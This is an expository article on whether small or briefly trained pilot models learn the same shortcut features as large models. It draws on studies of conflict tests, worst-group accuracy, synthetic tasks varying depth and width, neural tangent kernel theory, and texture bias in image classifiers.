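# Whether small or briefly trained models learn the same shortcut features as large models

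## What a pilot run is meant to predict about shortcuts

A shortcut feature, also called a spurious feature, is a property of the input that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in the conditions where people will use the model. The usual example is an image classifier that identifies cows by detecting grass. Most pictures of cows also show grass, so the classifier is usually right, but it fails when the cow is on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many such cases. In one, a pneumonia detector had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and got passable results by combining that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

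The animal itself is the core feature here: it defines the task, and it still gives the right answer when the grass is gone. If the trained network follows grass instead, grass is its proxy. Its reliance on grass is how far its output changes when someone swaps the background and leaves the cow alone. (A feature can be present inside a network and play no part in its answers, in which case reliance is zero.)

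*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, defines spuriousness relative to a task. A background of grass or water is a shortcut for a model that should tell waterbirds from landbirds by their anatomy, but a legitimate feature for one that should classify by habitat. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world from those introduced by data collection, such as a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures. More careful collection removes the signature, but any faithful sample will still link waterbirds with water because they spend more time there than landbirds do.

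### Train small, inspect, correct, train large

A pilot run is meant to reveal shortcuts, such as a cow classifier's reliance on grass, before an expensive training run. The developer trains a small model, or trains a model only briefly, on the planned data and finds out which proxies it follows. The developer then changes the data so that those features no longer predict the label. For cows, this could mean pasting them onto random backgrounds, or collecting photographs of cows on beaches until grass is equally common in images with and without cows. The full run then starts on the corrected data.

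*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how data teams at AI companies routinely train small models to choose between recipes for pretraining data. With a 125-million-parameter model, a slight increase in the learning rate, the size of each training update, reversed which of two datasets looked better. Using very small learning rates mostly fixed this problem, and the small model's ranking of 23 recipes then had a rank correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from tuned one-billion-parameter models. But these results concern average loss, and a pilot can rank datasets correctly and still miss a shortcut.

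For shortcuts themselves, inspection and correction have been demonstrated at a single model size. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) describes SPIRE, a pipeline for classifiers that detect objects in photographs. SPIRE erases one object from an image and counts how often the prediction about another object changes. When it erased the people from pictures of tennis rackets, the racket prediction changed 63% of the time. On unedited photographs, the model detected 86.6% of rackets when people were present and 41.2% when they were not. SPIRE then adds and removes objects in the training images so that the presence of a person carries no information about the presence of a racket, and retrains the model. This does not test whether a list of cues found in a small model also applies to a large one.

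Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) used models of different sizes in *Learning from others' mistakes*. They trained a language model with 4 million parameters on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Then they sorted 1,000 training examples that this model got wrong with high confidence. In 43% of them, the model had predicted contradiction and the second sentence contained a negation word. In another 43%, it had predicted entailment and the two sentences shared many words. Other researchers had already found both cues by hand.

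The correction step was unusual because it left the data unchanged. Sanh and colleagues froze the small model and added its scores to those of a 110-million-parameter model during training. When the small model is confident and right, the sum is already correct, so the large model learns little from the example. It has to compensate for the small model's confident errors, and this works without anyone identifying the cue.

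### Measuring reliance

Checking a model for shortcuts requires a special test, because developers ordinarily test on a random part of their data, and if the cows stand on grass in the training images, they do in the test images too. Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example in which a three-layer network learned to separate stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on held-out images but dropped to random guessing once location no longer matched the label. Shape, location and the number of white pixels each predicted the label in the original images, so testing on more images of that sort could not have revealed which rule the network had learned. A conflict test can reveal this because it uses examples on which the shortcut and the core feature point to different answers.

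In this invented example, two models sort photographs into cows and camels. In the ordinary test set, 95% of the images have the expected background, grass for cows and sand for camels, and both models score 94%. On 1,000 conflict images, with cows on sand and camels on grass, the first model gives the answer that matches the background 800 times and the second 300 times, so their accuracies are 20% and 70%. Their ordinary scores are still equal because only one test image in twenty is a conflict image, and the first model gets 97.9% of the other images right while the second gets 95.3%. With only two classes, every mistake on a conflict image matches the background, whatever caused it. The second model's 4.7% error rate on images with the expected background could account for about 47 of its 300 mistakes. Runs that differ only in their random seed can also get noticeably different scores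 on conflict images.

When the data already contain a few conflict examples, researchers often report worst-group accuracy. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset of photographed birds placed on land or water backgrounds and divided into four groups by bird and background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land. A network trained in the standard way scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. A low worst-group score is not always due to a shortcut, since a group can also do badly because its images are hard or because there are so few of them.

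Why would a network prefer grass to cows in the first place? Part of the answer is predictivity, which is how often a feature gives the correct label in the training data. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, add availability, or how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. In their synthetic data each example has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and two hidden numbers, $z_c$ for the core feature and $z_s$ for the shortcut. The predictivity of feature $i$ is

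$$\rho_i = \Pr(y = \operatorname{sign}(z_i)).$$

The researchers made the shortcut more available by amplifying its signal in the input. They then measured how much more closely a network's answers followed the shortcut than the statistically optimal classifier's answers did. The optimal classifier is the right baseline because it also makes some use of a shortcut that carries information. When the core feature was right 90% of the time, the shortcut was right 85% of the time and the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong, networks relied on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier would.

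Predictivity is a property of the data, so it is the same for a pilot and a full run that share a dataset. Availability depends partly on the network, so it may well change when the network does. In the stars and moons example, which is an extreme case, Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, a design that treats all parts of an image alike, could not have taken the location shortcut at all. A convolutional pilot would therefore have failed to predict that a fully connected network would take the shortcut in the full run.

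### What counts as the same shortcut

Suppose the model with 800 background answers is the pilot and the one with 300 is the full run. They learned the same shortcut in the sense that both use the background, but they use it to different degrees. If the photographs also carry watermarks, it also matters whether both models rely more on the background than on the watermark, because two models can use the same cues and differ on which is strongest.

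A developer who just wants to know what to randomize needs only the weakest of these claims, that the pilot and the full run learn the same shortcut features. To forecast how often the full run will fail, the developer needs both runs to rely on those features to the same degree. A developer who can correct only a few cues needs the cues to have the same order of strength in both runs. That order matters again after the correction, because mitigating one shortcut may increase dependence on others, as Li and colleagues found in work cited by the survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024).

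There is better evidence that small and large models learn the same shortcut than that they rely on it to the same degree. Sanh and colleagues tested their small and large models on sentence pairs that share many words although the first sentence does not entail the second. Both models usually treated the shared words as a sign of entailment, but the small one did so almost every time. It got 0.44% of the pairs right, while the large one, trained without the correction, got 26.74%.

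Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, come closest to testing the idea behind a pilot run. They inspected one ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and found 630 spurious links between a feature and a class, spread over 357 classes. They then compared the accuracy of 89 other models on images where those cues were strong and images where they were weak. Every model did worse when the cues were weak, typically by 10 to 30 percentage points. The drops in each class had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models, so a pair shared about half of the variance between classes. The cues found in one network were therefore a good guide to what would reduce the other models' accuracy, but only a moderate guide to how much. The comparison mixes architectures and training methods, though, and does not isolate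 the effect of size. The CLIP models, which had learned from more data than the rest, were unusually robust.

The most common shortcut can change with model size even when accuracy barely does. *To See or To Please* (2026) compares two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images. From 7 to 72 billion parameters, the share of test cases in which the model answered from language alone fell from 27.5% to 4.7%, while "visual sycophancy", in which the model goes along with the question despite what it sees, rose from 25.5% to 40.1%. Accuracy rose only from 72.1% to 73.5%. These categories of failure fit the definition of a shortcut feature only loosely, but a developer who ranked them by the smaller model's results would have put answering from language alone first, although visual sycophancy was more common in the larger model.

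### Four outcomes and what they cost

Between a pilot and the full run, a shortcut can persist, fade, grow, or appear in only one of the two. A shortcut that appears only in the pilot is a very different case from one that appears only in the full run. The counts below are invented and continue the example of the 1,000 conflict images. In this example, the full run uses uncorrected data.

| Outcome | Background answers, pilot | Background answers, full run | Consequence for the developer |
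|---|---|---|---|
| Carries over | 800 | 780 | The correction is worth its price |
| Fades | 800 | 300 | The correction helps, by less than the pilot suggested |
| Grows | 300 | 800 | The developer may judge the cue tolerable and do too little |
| Pilot only | 800 | 50 | False alarm: effort spent on a cue the full run would ignore |
| Full run only | 50 | 800 | Miss: no warning, and the cue is in the finished model |

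Testing intermediate sizes does not always show whether a model's reliance on a shortcut will fade or grow with scale. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, notes that some measured behaviours get worse with size or follow a U-shape, which makes extrapolation from small models less reliable. Reliance on a cue could fall from one pilot size to the next, then rise again in the full run.

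A false alarm can do more harm than wasting a few weeks of somebody's time. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) demonstrates the claim in its title both theoretically and experimentally. The correction can also introduce a new cue. Plumb and colleagues warn that if a developer hides people behind grey boxes only in pictures with rackets, grey boxes come to predict rackets perfectly. Often a cue can't simply be removed, because it is a core feature of another class. In the ImageNet study, Wang and colleagues found that this was true of 63.8% of the spurious features. Flowers, for example, are a shortcut for recognizing the monarch butterfly but a core feature of the daisy.

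Even a well-aimed correction can lower a large model's ordinary accuracy. In experiments by Sanh and colleagues, the correction raised accuracy on the conflicting sentence pairs from 26.74% to 56.41% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 84.52% to 81.35%. With a stronger pilot of 41 million parameters, the large model reached 97% on the conflicting pairs but only 28% on ordinary ones, which is worse than guessing among three labels. A stronger pilot is right for good reasons more often, and a method that steers the large model away from all the pilot's confident answers discards those reasons along with the shortcuts.

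Still, a miss is usually worse than a false alarm. The developer has already paid for the full run, ordinary test scores look fine, and nobody has written a conflict test for a cue that the pilot didn't reveal. This is a reason to act on weak signals from a pilot when the correction takes little effort.

If a developer corrects the data because the pilot model relied on a shortcut, they never learn whether the large model would have relied on it too. They can't tell whether the pilot gave a useful warning or a false alarm unless they train both the small and the large model on the uncorrected data.

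### Parameters, data and steps

"Larger" can mean more parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), more training data, or more training steps, and each could affect reliance on shortcuts differently. Extra parameters might let a network extract a core feature that a smaller one can't, or memorise the rare exceptions. If most cows in a dataset stand on grass, adding data in the same proportions leaves grass just as predictive, although the number of cows on beaches goes up. Geirhos and colleagues see no sign that shortcut opportunities disappear when a dataset merely grows by orders of magnitude.

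The number of training steps can matter a great deal. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training on Waterbirds after a small fixed number of passes through the data, average accuracy was 93.8% but worst-group accuracy was only 6.7%. The same type of network trained to convergence had a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. A short pilot would have exposed the background problem but badly overstated it. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) gives some theoretical support for the idea that short runs can expose such problems, showing that spurious features can be identified from a two-layer network's output early in training.

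Most comparisons of published models cannot separate these routes, because developers who follow the standard recipe for allocating computing power increase parameters and training data together. Canale calls parameter count alone an ambiguous axis for this reason. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), which tests five series of vision-language models with language components of 1 to 72 billion parameters, notes that larger models within a series often have different vision components too. The problem is worse across generations. *To See or To Please* reports a visual sycophancy rate of 25.5% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and 3.9% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, a bigger difference than the tenfold increase in size produced within the older generation.

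## Small synthetic tasks in which depth and capacity are varied

Researchers write the data for a synthetic task, so they can set how often the shortcut is right. They can also add a layer to the network while keeping everything else fixed. The results show what can change between a small model and a large one, and sometimes why, but the networks are tiny, so the results are a poor guide to how often such changes happen in practice.

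### Predictivity and availability as separate settings

In the synthetic data that Hermann and colleagues built, predictivity and availability each have their own setting. For an example with label $y$, the researchers draw each hidden number $z_i$ from a bell curve with variance 1, centred on $y\mu_i$. The further $\mu_i$ is from zero, the more often the sign of $z_i$ matches the label: a $\mu_i$ of 1.28 makes a feature right 90% of the time, and 1.04 makes it right 85% of the time. The network never receives the hidden numbers themselves. Its input is a list of 100 numbers,

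$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c,$$

in which $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions and $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ are amplification factors. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut's signal larger without making it right more often.

After training, the researchers query the network at 900 points spread evenly over the possible pairs of $z_s$ and $z_c$, about half of which are conflicts. If the network's answer $\hat y$ is 1 for the positive class and 0 for the negative one, its score is

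$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left(\left|\sum_i \hat y_i \operatorname{sign}(z_{s,i})\right| - \left|\sum_i \hat y_i \operatorname{sign}(z_{c,i})\right|\right).$$

A network that follows only the shortcut scores +1, one that follows only the core feature scores −1, and one that weighs them equally scores 0. A network's shortcut bias is its score minus the optimal classifier's score on the same points.

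The researchers tested the effect of depth on the data in which the shortcut is slightly less predictive than the core feature but 64 times as strong. Bias rose as they added layers. They also varied the width of the layers, but report a trend only for depth. In another experiment, they compared linear and nonlinear networks that were otherwise identical. A linear network only scales and adds its inputs, however many layers it has, while a nonlinear one also applies a function between layers, such as a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The nonlinear networks had the larger bias, and a single hidden layer of ReLUs was enough to produce a bias.

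Hermann and colleagues also prove a version of this result for very wide two-layer networks. Linear networks show no preference for the more available feature. ReLU networks are more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and $\mu_i$, so enough amplification can outweigh lower predictivity. But the difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative of the paper's sensitivity measure, so the theorem establishes the direction of the bias but gives little idea of its size.

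The depth result suggests that a pilot with fewer layers than the full run, trained on the same data, would find the right shortcut but understate the full model's reliance on it. Some of the depth effect may instead reflect how far training had progressed, since the standard recipe gave networks 100 passes through 3,200 examples at one learning rate. If depth itself matters, *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) offers a possible explanation. In the image classifiers studied there, shallow layers mostly contributed by encoding the shortcut and deep layers by losing the core feature, although the pattern varied with the dataset and the architecture.

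### The kernel account

One line of theory uses the neural tangent kernel to explain why a network would learn the shortcut first. The kernel measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. It is the dot product of two lists, one for each example, that record how much the output would change if each parameter moved slightly. If the kernel is large, a training step that corrects the output on the first example will also push the output on the second in the same direction. It would typically be larger for two photographs of cows on grass than for a cow on grass and a cow on a beach.

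The values for all pairs of training examples form a matrix. Its eigenvectors are patterns across the training set, such as "positive on the grass pictures, negative on the sand pictures", and training corrects each pattern independently of the others. With a squared-error loss and a fixed kernel, the error left in pattern $v_i$ after time $t$ is

$$\langle v_i, Y - f\rangle = e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\,\langle v_i, Y\rangle,$$

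where $Y$ holds the labels, $f$ the network's outputs, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda_i$ is the pattern's eigenvalue. A pattern with a large eigenvalue is learned quickly. If one eigenvalue is ten times another, then by the time the first pattern's error has fallen to 1%, 63% of the second pattern's error remains.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) applies this to clustered data in which most examples are in clusters that share the shortcut and a few are in clusters that contradict it. (An eigenfunction is the counterpart of an eigenvector for a continuous data distribution.) It shows that, in a linear network, the directions of the heavily populated clusters have the largest eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a related result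 about early training under a different model of the data.

Being learned first would not matter much if the core feature caught up. Lim and colleagues show that in their setting it does not catch up fully. When the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, the weight that the trained network gives to the direction of cluster $k$ has size

$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\sum_i \pi_i\sigma_i^2 + \pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2},$$

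where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\mu_k$ its centre and $\sigma_k^2$ its variance. Suppose two clusters hold 45% of the data each, two hold 5% each, and all the centres have length 1. With a variance of 0.1, the large clusters get weights of 0.82 and the small ones 0.33. With a variance of 0.001, the weights are 0.998 and 0.98, and the imbalance has almost vanished. So the shortcut's lasting influence depends on scatter within the clusters as well as on their sizes.

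This result is compatible with the finding that linear networks are unbiased, because the two papers measure different things. Hermann and colleagues subtract an optimal classifier's reliance on the shortcut from the model's, and in their data the optimal classifier is itself linear. Lim and colleagues subtract nothing, and their formula describes the best linear fit to the training distribution. Much of the influence they find would probably count as justified under Hermann and colleagues' measure, though it would still hurt a model deployed where the shortcut fails.

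The kernel account implies that shortcuts should carry over from a pilot to a full run, but Lim and colleagues did not test this. As a network gets wider, its kernel approaches a fixed form that depends on the architecture and the data, so two sufficiently wide networks of the same design should learn the same features in the same order. In a linear network, even depth does not change the order, because extra layers multiply the whole kernel by a constant. But real networks have finite width, and their kernels change during training.

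Lim and colleagues report an encouraging but narrower result for a ResNet-18, a common image classifier with 18 layers. On Waterbirds and CelebA images, the kernel's top patterns aligned better with "shortcut labels", chosen to match the network's predictions, than with the true labels. A developer could compute the same alignment in a pilot, although Lim and colleagues warn that it may miss a weaker shortcut when a stronger one dominates the labels.

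### A task in which the deeper network drops the shortcut

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found the opposite effect of depth. Their networks are small transformers, the design behind most language models, in which components called attention heads determine which parts of the input to combine. Each input is a sequence of five integers between 0 and 19, and the task is to classify their sum as odd or even. The shortcut is to check only whether the largest number is odd or even. For 4, 9, 2, 17 and 1, the sum is 33 and the largest number is 17, both odd, so the shortcut gives the right answer. For 3, 14, 7, 18 and 5, the sum is 47 but the largest number, 18, is even, so this is a conflict example.

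A shortcut's predictivity, $r$, is the proportion of training examples on which it is right. Chou and Hoang set it to 50%, 70% or 90% and always used 16,384 training examples. They trained networks with one or two layers and one or two heads per layer for 15,000 passes through the data, with 30 random seeds for each combination. They tested each network on 2,048 conflict examples every 100 passes, and counted a run as a success if the network got all of them right in any test.

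| Network | Successes, $r$ = 50% | Successes, $r$ = 70% | Successes, $r$ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | 10 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 1 layer, 2 heads | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| 2 layers, 1 head | 3 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 0 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

Suppose a developer's data have $r$ = 90%, the pilot is the smallest network in the table, and the full run is the largest. Every pilot run follows the shortcut, and none ever gets more than 3% of the conflict examples right. Guessing would get about 50%, but a network that has fully adopted the shortcut gets every conflict example wrong. The developer then rebalances the data to $r$ = 50%, so that the largest number carries no information about the answer. The pilot improves from 0 successes to 10, which seems to confirm that the correction works, but the full run drops from 23 successes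 to none.

This is worse than an ordinary false alarm because the pilot leads to the wrong conclusion about the correction itself, and testing the correction at pilot scale makes that conclusion more convincing. Rebalancing the data removed the shortcut, but the large network trained on the balanced data then failed to learn the sum.

The outcome also depends on the seed. Even in the best cell of the table, 7 of 30 runs never reached the true rule, so a single full run could match the pilot by chance.

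### Why the shortcut might help

Chou and Hoang propose saturation as the explanation. With the usual cross-entropy loss, an example whose correct answer gets probability $p$ contributes an error signal of size $1-p$, so the examples the network gets most wrong change its parameters most. Once the network has learned the shortcut, it is confident and right on most of the data, and those examples produce almost no gradient. It is confident and wrong on the conflict examples, which still produce a large gradient. Chou and Hoang argue that this remaining gradient eventually produces a circuit for the true rule if the network has enough capacity.

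They put the minimum advantage of the conflict examples at $r/(1-r)$, or 9 to 1 when $r$ is 90%. The same figure follows from the loss, which a network that knows only the shortcut minimises by giving the shortcut's answer a probability of exactly $r$. The error signal is then $1-r = 0.1$ on an example where the shortcut is right and $r = 0.9$ on a conflict example. The one-layer, one-head networks closely matched the formula, with measured ratios of 8.8 at $r$ = 90% and 2.4 at 70%, where the formula gives 2.3.

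The same arithmetic shows that the explanation is incomplete. Each conflict example has nine times the signal, but there are only a ninth as many of them, so the two groups' total signals are equal. The one-layer networks stayed at this balance, with the gradients from the two groups pointing in almost exactly opposite directions at the end of training. The amplified signal can't explain why some networks learn the true rule and others don't, since both have it. Chou and Hoang's explanation is that the true rule can form in a second layer while the first keeps the shortcut. In the two-layer, two-head networks, the signal ratio averaged 16.8, well above 9. But they measured it at the end of training, when most of those networks had already learned the rule, so the higher ratio may be a result of learning it.

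Measurements inside the networks show the shortcut being displaced. At $r$ = 90%, attention heads in both small and large networks first came to focus on the largest number. In the one-layer, one-head networks, 99% of the attention was still on that number at the end of training. In the two-layer, two-head networks that succeeded, the share had dropped to 22%, compared with 62% in those that failed. The change began anywhere from a few hundred to more than 10,000 passes into training, and until then the large network looked just like the small one on conflict examples. Chou and Hoang call this evidence correlational because they did not intervene on the gradients or the attention to see whether success followed.

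Another possible explanation would make the result less general. To use the shortcut, a network must work out whether a number is odd or even, and it needs the same operation for the sum. A network that learns the shortcut may therefore have learned half of the true rule, and must then apply the operation to all five numbers and combine the results. The measurements fit this explanation. When the focus on the largest number was at its peak, the two-layer, two-head networks trained at $r$ = 90% already encoded parity strongly, with a correlation of 0.80 out of a possible 0.87. At $r$ = 50% the correlation was 0.29. Detecting grass is not a useful part of detecting cows, so if this explanation is right, an imbalance of backgrounds would bring no similar benefit.

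### How far the capacity threshold holds

The results depend on a generous definition of success, which counts any run that got every conflict example right at one check, even if it later fell back to the shortcut. When Chou and Hoang strengthened weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head runs succeeded at $r$ = 90%, but 15 of those later fell back to the shortcut, leaving 6 successful models at the end of training.

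The threshold between one and two layers also depends on the task. It appears again when the shortcut is the parity of the first number. At $r$ = 90%, the two-layer, two-head networks succeed in 23 of 30 runs, while each one-layer design succeeds in at most 2. When the integers run only from 0 to 10, which makes the sum easier to learn, the largest network succeeds in 10 of 10 runs at every value of $r$. Rebalancing no longer does harm in that setting, although the smallest network still succeeds in only 1 of 10 runs at $r$ = 90%.

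In one task the order reverses, and the one-layer network does better than the two-layer ones. The network must give the remainder when the sum of the numbers is divided by three, and the shortcut is the remainder of the largest number. Since there are three possible answers, an uninformative shortcut is right a third of the time. When the shortcut was right half of the time, the one-layer, one-head network succeeded in 15 of 30 runs. No two-layer network succeeded in more than 8 of 30 at any ratio. A one-layer pilot would therefore have overestimated how often the two-layer full run succeeds. Chou and Hoang have no explanation for the reversal and consider the capacity threshold the finding least likely to hold in other settings.

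The effect of the ratio held up better. On all four main tasks, two-layer networks did no better at the uninformative ratio than at any other, and usually did worse. Chou and Hoang did not test the standard correction algorithms, such as those that give rare groups more weight, so the result applies to balanced data as a target, not to how well those algorithms perform.

So depth increased the bias in one synthetic task and, in most versions of another, helped the network overcome it. The difference may lie in how hard the core feature is to compute. In the data of Hermann and colleagues, the core feature is as simple as the shortcut but fainter, so the task does not require a second layer. The core feature is also right only 90% of the time, so a network that ignored the shortcut entirely would lose useful information. The sum in Chou and Hoang's task is always right but takes several steps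 to compute, which an extra layer can supply. This comparison is an inference across two papers that also differ in architecture and length of training. Even when the core feature is hard to compute, a second layer may not be enough. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that in a two-layer ReLU network a simple spurious feature eventually suppresses a more complex true one.

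### Rare features and width

In both tasks so far, the data contained plenty of evidence for the core feature. Even at $r$ = 90%, Chou and Hoang's networks trained on more than 1,600 conflict examples. Real data may contain far fewer. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) studies how networks of different widths handle rare material, though it does not study shortcuts.

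Their synthetic data mix 32 regression tasks, some common and some rare. All of them pass through one shared layer of $N$ units. Each task $k$ has a frequency $\pi_k$ and several features with strengths $\lambda_{k,j}$, and Huang and colleagues define the utility of a feature as

$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k\lambda_{k,j}.$$

They prove that the best network of width $N$ keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility and drops the rest. Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another makes up 5%, and each has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06. The rare task's main feature ranks fifth, with a utility of 0.05. A network with four units therefore uses all four on the common task, including features that barely matter, and learns nothing about the rare one.

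Training ten times longer on the synthetic tasks brought no further improvement. Huang and colleagues describe an update-and-forget loop in which a small network learns a little from each rare example, but updates from common examples overwrite it before the next rare example arrives. To isolate this effect, they withheld the rare task for a fixed number of steps and then supplied the missing examples in one batch, which kept the overall frequency the same. Longer gaps hurt all the networks, but hurt narrow ones much more. In wide networks the common tasks were almost fully learned, so they produced little gradient and overwrote less. Chou and Hoang describe a similar saturation, except that here it depends on width.

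Huang and colleagues then trained language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary text. They mixed in two artificial tasks that required the model to learn a hidden numerical value for each of 100 arbitrary tokens and then compare or add the values. Examples of these tasks appeared at frequencies from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer versions, and they also answered correctly on pairs held out from training, so they had not just memorised the examples. In the 20-million-parameter model, updates from ordinary text often conflicted with those the artificial task needed, but the one-billion-parameter model showed almost no such interference. Huang and colleagues did not test larger models or models trained for unusually long, and they caution that results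 might differ at more extreme frequencies.

By inference, a small pilot may miss a core feature that helps on only a few examples. Suppose 5% of the cows in a dataset stand on beaches and the rest stand on grass. A network that detects grass already classifies the rest correctly, so learning the animal's shape reduces the error mainly on the beach pictures. The shape is then only as useful as a rare feature, even though a cow is in every picture. A small pilot would drop it in favour of grass and other common patterns, while a large network might learn both. The pilot's results would then correctly show that grass is a shortcut but overstate how much the full run relies on it.

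The inference could fail in at least two ways. First, the tasks in Huang and colleagues' synthetic data use separate parts of the input, and the network is told which task it faces, whereas grass and cow shape appear in the same picture and compete as predictors of the same label. Second, a large network could use its spare capacity to memorise the individual beach pictures, which would lower its training error without teaching it the shape of a cow.

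They suggest that raising a task's frequency may be more efficient than enlarging the model. That points towards collecting more beach pictures, which should help both the pilot and the full run. But Chou and Hoang's largest networks did worse as conflict examples became more common. Which result is the better guide probably depends on whether learning the shortcut also teaches the network part of the core feature, as the parity shortcut may and the grass shortcut presumably does not.

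The utility rule also applies equally to core and spurious features. A watermark that appears in one picture in a thousand, always with the same label, is a rare feature, so by the same reasoning a small pilot would never learn it but a large network might, which would count as a miss. If the pilot is too narrow, training it for longer would not reveal the watermark. A developer would have to use a wider pilot or make such cues more common in the pilot's data, which requires suspecting them in advance.

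## Texture, backgrounds and watermarks in image classifiers

Researchers don't control how often a shortcut predicts the correct label in ordinary photographs, so they have to find the cue first and then build a test for it. They have done this for texture, watermarks and backgrounds, and have tested published classifiers ranging from ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, to a model with 22 billion. These models differ in training data, architecture and training method as well as size.

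### The cue-conflict test

The best-known conflict test for image classifiers comes from Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (CNNs are convolutional networks). They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. A ResNet-50 shown a cat with elephant skin assigned a probability of 63.9% to Indian elephant, 26.4% to indri (a kind of lemur) and 9.6% to black swan, leaving almost nothing for any kind of cat.

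The full test has 1,280 such images in 16 broad classes, made from 160 shape pictures and 48 texture pictures. If a model names the shape class on $n_s$ images and the texture class on $n_t$, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}.$$

The shape bias score excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture class. People score 96%, ResNet-50 scores about 23%, and most vision models score between 20% and 30%.

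*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 90 people with 52 models trained on between 1 million and about 1 billion images. Several kinds of model came closer to the human shape bias than standard convolutional networks did, but none reached it. More training data brought the largest gain in accuracy across 17 sets of altered images. Most of those sets contain noise, blur or similar damage, so the gain is not a finding about texture in particular.

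*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) is the usual source for the shape bias of large models. It describes ViT-22B, a vision transformer trained on 4 billion images. A vision transformer cuts each image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, one version of ViT-22B had a shape bias of 87%, then the highest recorded for a vision model.

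Taken alone, these figures suggest that texture is a shortcut larger models rely on less, but the trend is less consistent in models that combine vision with language. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that changing the size of the language component raised or lowered shape bias by a few percent, with no pattern, and that the largest models were not the most shape-biased. GPT-4V had one of the lowest shape-bias scores in the study.

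### Newer measurements of the same bias

Two recent papers dispute the original finding that ResNet-50 has a strong texture bias. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) points out that the texture half of a cue-conflict image also carries colour and pieces of outline, so a model that answers "elephant" may be using more than texture. The shape bias measured in humans may also be too high, because participants answered by choosing icons, which could have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure.

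Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, also object to how shape bias is calculated. A model that names the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2% gets the same shape bias as one that names them on 80% and 20%. Shape bias can therefore rise just because a model has become worse at recognizing textures. When the researchers stored ResNets at lower numerical precision, shape bias rose in this way, while the networks' ability to use either cue declined on the researchers' own test.

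The measured preference for texture also depends on which answers are permitted. The usual procedure considers only a few of the model's 1,000 classes. For convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, Kim and colleagues found average accuracies of 20% for shape and 30% for texture with the restricted list, but 4% and 21% when all 1,000 classes were allowed. By those averages, texture's share of the answers that match either shape or texture rises from 60% to 84%, for the same networks and images.

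Their replacement uses 6,000 images in 20 classes. Each image contains only a shape cue or only a texture cue, and the score depends on how high the correct class ranks among all the model's answers. ResNet-50's texture preference is 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one. The two numbers are not quite comparable, because the new test measures how well a model can use each cue by itself, and a network could be equally good with both and still follow texture when they disagree. The curators also chose classes with an especially distinctive shape or texture, which may not represent ImageNet as a whole. Even so, 0.77 as a measure of ResNet-50's texture shortcut depends heavily on how the old test was built.

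### What changed between ResNet-50 and ViT-22B

ViT-22B has nearly 900 times as many parameters as ResNet-50, was trained on thousands of times as many images, and has a different architecture, so the jump from 23% to 87% cannot be attributed to any one of these differences.

There is good evidence that changing the training data is enough to make a network classify by shape instead of texture. Geirhos and Michaelis trained the same ResNet-50 architecture on Stylized-ImageNet, in which style transfer makes texture useless for predicting the class. The network learned to classify by shape, so the architecture already had the capacity to do so.

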